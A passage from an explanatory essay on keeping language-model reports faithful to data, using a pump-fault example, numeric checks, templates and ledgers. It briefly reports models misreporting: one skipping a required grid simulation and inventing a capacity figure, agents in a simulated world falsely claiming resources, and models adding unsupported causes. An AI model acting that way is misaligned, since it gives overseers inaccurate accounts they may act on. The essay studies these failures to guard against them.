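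An external estimator can also produce precise but wrong results. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the tables misdescribe the monitored system. If the vibration alarm really sounds for 40% of healthy bearings, its likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of a fault after one alarm is 0.18. An engine still using the old rate of 20% would print 0.3077, and an operator could find the four decimal places as convincing as a fluent paragraph.

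Omitting a state can cause larger errors than using a wrong rate. Suppose 2% of the pumps are healthy but have a loose sensor that sets off the alarm at every reading. The table shows the probability of a faulty bearing after several alarms in a row, for an estimator that has only the states "faulty" and "healthy" and for one that also includes the loose sensor.

| Alarms in a row | Two states | Loose sensor included |
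|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 29% |
| 3 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 62% |

The two-state estimator has to divide all the probability between its two states, so every false alarm from the loose sensor raises the probability it assigns to a fault. The engine's warning about impossible readings wouldn't help, because five alarms in a row are improbable for a healthy bearing but still possible.

Unlike a paragraph, the tables make predictions that engineers can check. The two-state estimator predicts that 38% of pumps will sound the alarm again at the reading after a first alarm. With the loose sensors, the true figure is 43%. An engineer could detect the difference from a few hundred past alarms and then add the missing state. If a rate is not known exactly, Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest treating it as part of the hidden state, so that the readings update it too, though this makes the calculation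 harder. An estimator can also learn its tables from data, but the guarantees then apply to the learned tables, which may not match the pump's behavior.

### Misread observations

When a language model acts as the sensor, it can corrupt the evidence before the estimator receives it. Jain and Krishnamurthy's design can account for this if someone first measures how the model answers when the true state is known. They suggest measuring this with simulated or public data.

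Suppose technicians' notes mention grinding for 80% of faulty bearings and 20% of healthy ones, and the model misreads one note in ten, in either direction. It will report grinding for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of faulty bearings and 26% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.8, so a report of grinding raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 24% instead of 31%. Occasional errors weaken the evidence, but the estimate remains right on average.

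This works only if the model makes the same errors in use as it did during the measurements. An update to the model, a new style of note, or an earlier report in the prompt could change those errors. A model that has just read about "advanced wear in the drive-end bearing" may be more likely to find grinding in an ambiguous note, and the earlier report would then affect the estimate as if it were a new observation. The developer can prevent this by giving the model each new note by itself, just as the Belief-State Engine starts every round with a fresh prompt.

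The list of permitted answers should also include "not stated". If the model can only answer "yes" or "no", it has to treat a note that doesn't mention noise as evidence one way or the other. The experiments with absent images suggest that ordinary code should also confirm that the note or image arrived before the model answers questions about it. Code can also copy numerical readings straight to the estimator, so that no language model handles them.

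### Systems without a usable list of states

The basic version of the engine stores a probability for every state, and the work of the transition step grows with the square of the number of states. The six computers needed 64 states, which is easy. Online Boutique, the test service with 60 components and 15 kinds of fault, has 900 possible single faults, and a computer can handle those too. But if every component can have its own fault at the same time, there are 16⁶⁰ combinations, a 73-digit number that is too large for this method.

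Approximate methods can handle some of these cases. A particle filter tracks a weighted sample of possible states instead of all of them, and other methods reduce computation by treating parts of the system as independent where they nearly are. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest both as replacements for their exact filter but do not determine how much accuracy would be lost.

For other systems, such as a phone app halfway through a task, nobody can list the possible states, because they depend on the app, the screen and what the user wanted. Anthropic's researchers could divide a model's possible beliefs into "real target" and "simulation", but they had no table of how often a model with each belief would write a particular sentence.

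In such cases, a state written in words may be the best available option, and it can be at least as good as a person's. Bishop and colleagues compared a language model's estimates with people's on a small sample of five phone tasks. Annotators judged the model's summary of progress correct 96.3% of the time and a human's 70.4%. The model did at least as well as people on the other four kinds of estimate.

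A developer can also apply the estimator to just the part of the problem that has only a few possible answers. For the pump, this is whether the bearing is faulty. The possible causes of the fault are harder to list, so the language model can suggest some, as long as the report keeps them separate from the 31% estimate and doesn't present them as findings.

### Evidence the estimator ignores

An estimator uses only the inputs its designers included. If a log contains the line "sensor bracket replaced this morning", a language model reading the raw log may infer that the alarm is suspect, but the pump's two-state filter cannot use that information. Similarly, in Gopal and Krishnan's study, the extraction program passed on no sign of the resent packets.

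In the Belief-State Engine's security test, a successful attack proved that a computer was vulnerable, and a failed one suggested that it might be secure. But the engine's table treated everything that followed an attack as uninformative, so the probabilities stayed the same. The prompt listed the computers the model had already broken into, but the model had no record of its failed attacks. After a failure, it saw the same probabilities as before and could easily attack the same computer again.

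Showing the model the raw history would fix that problem, but it would break the condition for the consistency proof and let the model commit early to a story again. A compromise is to run a second model on the raw data and restrict what it can do. It could point to the line about the sensor bracket and request an inspection, or propose a new kind of observation for the estimator. An engineer would then decide how much such a line should count, using past cases if there are any. Until then, the report would keep the 31% and show the warning about the bracket beside it.

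Under this compromise, an obvious sign of danger would have to wait for approval even when time is short. An operator could reduce the delay by letting the second model stop the pump, which is usually safe, but not change the estimate. It is still unknown how much protection the strict version provides. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned an ablation that would have added the last five actions and readings to the engine's prompt, but it was one of the seven they did not run.

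## Constraining and checking the text

Even when an external estimator correctly computes a 30.77% probability of a fault, the language model describing the result can write "37%" or attach "31%" to the wrong pump. Developers can guard against this by checking the numbers after the model writes them or by having a program insert them. Both methods work better on the numbers than on the sentences around them.

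### Numbers that have to match a record

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank, puts the check in the software that displays the answer. The system first retrieves the relevant data as a set of claims. For the pump, a claim might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | p4-fault |
| Indicator | Probability of a bearing fault |
| Entity | Pump 4 |
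| Time | 3 March, 14:00 |
| Value | 30.77 |
| Unit | % |

The prompt requires the model to put every number from the data inside a tag that names the claim. Ordinary code then looks up each claim and compares the values. A number that matches gets a verified mark and a link to the record. A number that doesn't match gets a warning, and an untagged number gets no mark.

A matching policy determines what counts as a match. It can require exact equality, or allow rounding, a change of scale ("5K" for 5,000) or an approximate value with a word such as "about". An approximate value v matches the recorded value v* if

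|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|)

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin relative to the recorded value.

Suppose the report reads "The probability of a bearing fault is 31%, or about a third", and the model has tagged both figures. If the software reads "a third" as 33.33%, the results are:

| Policy | "31%" | "about a third" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Warning | Warning |
| Rounding to a whole percentage | Verified | Warning |
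| Rounding, or "about" within 1 point | Verified | Warning |
| Rounding, or "about" within 3 points | Verified | Verified |

The difference between the two wordings would rarely change a decision. It matters only if missing a fault is between 2 and 2.25 times as bad as a needless inspection. The rounding rule is looser than it looks. It rounds both numbers before comparing them, so "30.6%" would also pass, because 30.6 and 30.77 both round to 31.

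Solatorio proves that a verified number always has a matching claim, that a correctly tagged number always gets its mark, and that a stricter policy can only remove marks. The model can't mark a number as verified by writing "verified", because only the display code assigns marks. The proofs are short because these properties follow almost directly from the definition of the checking code.

The paper gives no figures on how reliably models tag their numbers. In its sample conversation, a user asked about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The database returned 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software, which required an exact match, attached a warning. The model also called the figure "projected". Nothing in the retrieved record described it that way, and the checking code has no rule for that word.

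The code also doesn't check what the sentence claims about the number. "There is a 31% probability that the lubricant has failed" would pass if the model tagged the number with the claim about the bearing. A reader could find the mismatch by following the link. The code doesn't cover calculated values either, and Solatorio leaves them to future work. "Three times as likely as before the alarm" is about right, but no claim contains the figure three.

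Readers still see numbers that have no tag, and those numbers can be badly wrong. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system in which language models assess new connections to a power grid with simulation software. Asked about capacity, DeepSeek-R1 skipped the simulation and answered "approximately 127 MW" for a point with a verified limit of 3.9 MW. Under Solatorio's scheme, the 127 would appear unmarked, and a hurried planner might still use it. The developers of the grid system added three layers of checks, including one for answers written without the simulation. They detected no ungrounded numbers on their test prompts, but they don't claim a formal guarantee.

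### Letting a program insert the numbers

A stricter arrangement is to keep the model from writing the numbers. With a fixed template, an engineer writes a sentence such as "Probability of a bearing fault on {pump}: {probability}%" in advance, and a program fills the gaps. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, note that careful templates can guarantee against hallucinations, but that they take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic. For a pump with one alarm, these drawbacks are minor, and a template would have prevented the story about the outer race. Templates are harder to write for a cloud service with dozens of components and many kinds of fault.

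SymGen has the language model write a template. The model receives the data as named fields and writes a field's name wherever its value belongs. A program then inserts the values, and readers can hover over a number to see where it came from. The model can also write a calculation, so "100 − {fault_probability}" appears as 69% when the fault probability is 31%.

SymGen prevents copying errors in the numbers it inserts, but the model can still choose the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99.5% of the references correct. A program that searched the finished text for values matching the data found the right field less than half the time, so adding references afterwards is not an adequate substitute.

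The links helped readers less than this accuracy might suggest. In a test with 60 people, the researchers planted errors by replacing a reference with one that had a similar value. People who could see the sources took 20% less time to decide whether a summary was correct and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

### Fixing the claims before the model writes

SymGen also lets the model choose which numbers to report and what to say about them. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests claim-locked reporting, a system that removes most of this choice. Code first builds a list of permitted claims, each with a source, its numbers, a direction such as "increase", and a limit on how strongly the report may word it. Code also prints the numbers, and the language model writes only short linking passages.

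For the pump, the list might contain the 31% figure, with the alarm as its source and "possible fault" as the strongest wording allowed. It would not include lubricant breakdown, because no record supports it.

The researchers compared this system with free writing and with a hybrid template, in which the model picks the findings and numbers, and code turns them into sentences. They used clinical trial results and brain-scan data on obesity.

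| Measure | Free writing | Hybrid template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the numbers in repeated brain-scan reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Trial reports that reversed the result, among those with a clear direction | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Unsupported statements per brain-scan excerpt, counted by people | 1.65 | 2.33 | 0.53 |

The 98.5% largely results from the design, since code prints the same list every time. Repeated reports can also agree with each other and be wrong. In the trial reports, the list already contained the correct direction, so the 0% shows that the system preserved the direction, not that it could work it out. Members of the research team counted the unsupported statements, though they didn't know which system had produced each excerpt. They still found about one unsupported statement for every two claim-locked excerpts, presumably in the passages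 the model wrote.

A correct number can still mislead, as one of the brain-scan results shows. In one group of participants, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only eight did after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. The drop is unsurprising, because body mass index defines the two groups. A report that gives only the first figure could lead readers to think that obesity has an effect separate from body mass index. Solatorio's check would still verify that figure. The claim-locked system puts both figures in one claim and tells the model not to use phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

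### Weighting each word by the physical state

An earlier method acts while the model is generating the text. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, had language models write instructions for robots and chose each token by multiplying two numbers:

P(token | instruction, text so far) × G(text including the token | state)

P is the language model's probability for the token. G scores how well the text fits the physical situation, so it is low for "pick up the red block" if another block is on top of it. On tabletop tasks the robot had not trained on, the best version raised the success rate from 19% to 41% for arranging letters and from 28% to 50% for arranging blocks and bowls.

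Huang and colleagues tested the method only on planning robot actions, and it could choose the wrong word in a report. Suppose the language model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.9 and "healthy" 0.1, because most such reports describe faults. If G is the pump's state estimate, the products are 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 and 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07. The report would call the bearing faulty, though the state estimate makes it more than twice as likely to be healthy. The exact formula would divide by how common each text is in general, which could correct for this bias, but Huang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that all texts are equally common.

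Someone also has to supply G. Huang and colleagues built separate scoring functions for each kind of task and leave open whether a general one is possible. If nobody has sampled the lubricant, no function of the sensor data can determine whether "lubricant breakdown" fits the pump's condition.

### The unsupported "because"

A report can pass every check on its numbers and still mislead. Here is an invented example:

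> The vibration alarm on pump 4 sounded at 14:00. The probability of a bearing fault has risen from 10% to 31% because lubricant breakdown has damaged the outer race.

Every number matches a record. The clause after "because" contains no number, so Solatorio's software has nothing to check there. The data contain nothing about the lubricant, and the probability actually rose because the alarm sounded.

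The marks could even make the sentence more convincing. Solatorio warns that readers may take them as guaranteeing the whole answer, and leaves it to future work to study how readers respond. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), describes the same risk. A model writing up a simulation's results may add causal links that the simulation doesn't contain.

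A second model could check the sentence, but existing checkers have trouble even with simpler relations. Fan and colleagues tried two automatic methods on reports about 30 clinical trials. One of them, FActScore, splits a text into separate facts and checks each against the evidence. It gave a perfect 1.00 to a report that described a decrease as an increase, because the report reused numbers from the evidence. It gave 0.00 to a report that correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76. On average, it ranked claim-locked reporting last, although the human reviewers found no reversed results in those reports.

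SelfCheckGPT, the other method, compares several texts generated from the same prompt and treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. It ranked claim-locked reporting first. But a model that always gave the lubricant as the cause would also score highly, even when the lubricant was not the cause.

A checker may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that language models' verdicts on a claim can stay the same after researchers remove the supporting evidence. A checker like that might approve the lubricant story because poor lubrication often ruins bearings. The paper proposes a training method and reports that it ties verdicts more closely to the evidence without making them less accurate. Its example of the failure comes from Llama 3 8B, a small model from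 2024, so current checkers may do better.

*CausalVerify* (2026) comes closer to the problem by testing causal analyses that language models write. It measures whether an analysis recovers a known estimate, but explicitly does not assess which scientific claims a given setting justifies. A model could therefore score well and still add an unsupported explanation to a correct estimate.

None of these tests measures how often a checker catches an unsupported causal claim that appears alongside correct numbers. A company could measure this on closed maintenance cases by giving the checker some causal sentences that the records support and some that they don't. Suppose the checker rejects 80% of the unsupported sentences and 10% of the supported ones. If half of all the causal sentences are unsupported, about 18% of those it approves will be unsupported.

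A simpler rule would allow "because" only when the records contain a relevant finding, such as a lubricant test result. The report could list any other explanation under "possible causes, not tested". A program can enforce this if causes have their own field in the report, but it can't reliably find every causal claim in free prose. For example, "following last month's high-load running" implies a cause without using the word "because".

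### Rerunning the system without its input

A developer can routinely test the whole system by removing an input, as in the experiments with absent images, instead of judging sentences one by one. In a hypothetical test, the system writes 200 reports with the alarm reading and 200 without it.

| Cause given in the report | With the alarm reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lubricant breakdown | 60% | 58% |
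| Another cause | 25% | 24% |
| None | 15% | 18% |

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

(2 + 1 + 3) / 2 = 3 percentage points

Someone guessing from the cause alone whether the model had received the alarm reading would be right at most 51.5% of the time. With 200 reports in each column, chance alone could produce a difference this small. The developer can see how large such chance differences are by running the unaltered prompts twice and comparing the two sets.

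Even a large difference wouldn't show that the input supports the stated cause. Suppose the model names the lubricant as the cause in 60% of reports when the input includes the alarm reading and 5% when it doesn't. If the alarm responds equally to every kind of bearing fault, the reading affects the stated cause but carries no information about which kind of fault occurred. To test the stated cause, the developer needs cases in which a mechanic found the actual cause.

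Taillandier and colleagues propose changing an input instead of removing it. In a simulated economy, researchers could reverse a price incentive and check whether the agents' decisions shift in the direction that theory predicts. For the pump, changing "alarm" to "no alarm" should lower the reported confidence that there is a fault, while changing the serial number should make no difference. This avoids a problem with removal, where a model may behave differently just because something is missing. Taillandier and colleagues don't test the proposal in their review, but Anthropic used similar edits in its replays of the security incidents.

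### Judging decisions with the narrative hidden

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for people's failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with a fluent justification. They propose that evaluators judge simulated agents only from records of states and actions, such as positions, payments and votes, without seeing the agents' explanations.

In a maintenance department, a reviewer with the text hidden would see an entry like "one alarm, fault probability 31%, bearing replaced, no inspection" and might ask why nobody inspected the bearing first. She would be less likely to ask if she had read the paragraph about the outer race, because it describes the damage as if someone had seen it. Hiding the text tests the decision but not the report, so someone still has to check the prose separately. It can also keep the reviewer from seeing a good reason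 for the decision, such as a note that the pump had to run without a stop for the next month.

The review also proposes a way to measure the problem. People rate how plausible each decision seems, and researchers establish separately which decisions were valid. The index is

FF = 1 − AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two valid decisions get ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, and two invalid ones get 0.8 and 0.5. The valid decision has the higher rating in three of the four valid-invalid pairs, so AUC is 0.75 and the index is 0.25. An index of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and a higher index means they are misleading.

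A high index doesn't prove that fluency caused it, because people would also score 0.5 on decisions that are too hard to judge. Researchers could test this by having one group rate the decisions with the explanations and another without them. If the index is higher for the group that sees the explanations, the explanations are making judgement worse.

Taillandier and colleagues propose the index and the blind reviews but report no trials of either. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test, in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 were given each tool output by itself. However, those judges were models, and they lacked the original prompt as well as the narrative.

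The third safeguard is a deterministic ledger, a record that ordinary code maintains and that the model's text cannot change directly. When an agent claims to have paid for something, the code checks that the agent had the money before recording the payment. The review cites preliminary tests in a simulated world called *Emergence World*, where agents conversed plausibly while making false claims about their resources.

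A maintenance ledger could accept "bearing replaced" only if a technician had closed the work order and a bearing had left the storeroom. It could also require an inspection record before anyone entered "advanced wear" as a finding, which would keep a later model from treating the first model's story as an inspector's observation. Some simulation software already checks whether an action is possible before carrying it out, but the review gives no figures on how many errors such checks prevent.

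The ledger covers only the events its designers included, and a technician can close a work order without doing the work. Its precision can also make claims that were never checked against it seem credible. Taillandier and colleagues call the equivalent problem in simulations "physics washing", in which an exact model of roads or water flow makes untested assumptions about human behaviour look rigorous. In a pump report, a verified probability and a genuine work order number could make an unchecked story about the lubricant look credible.
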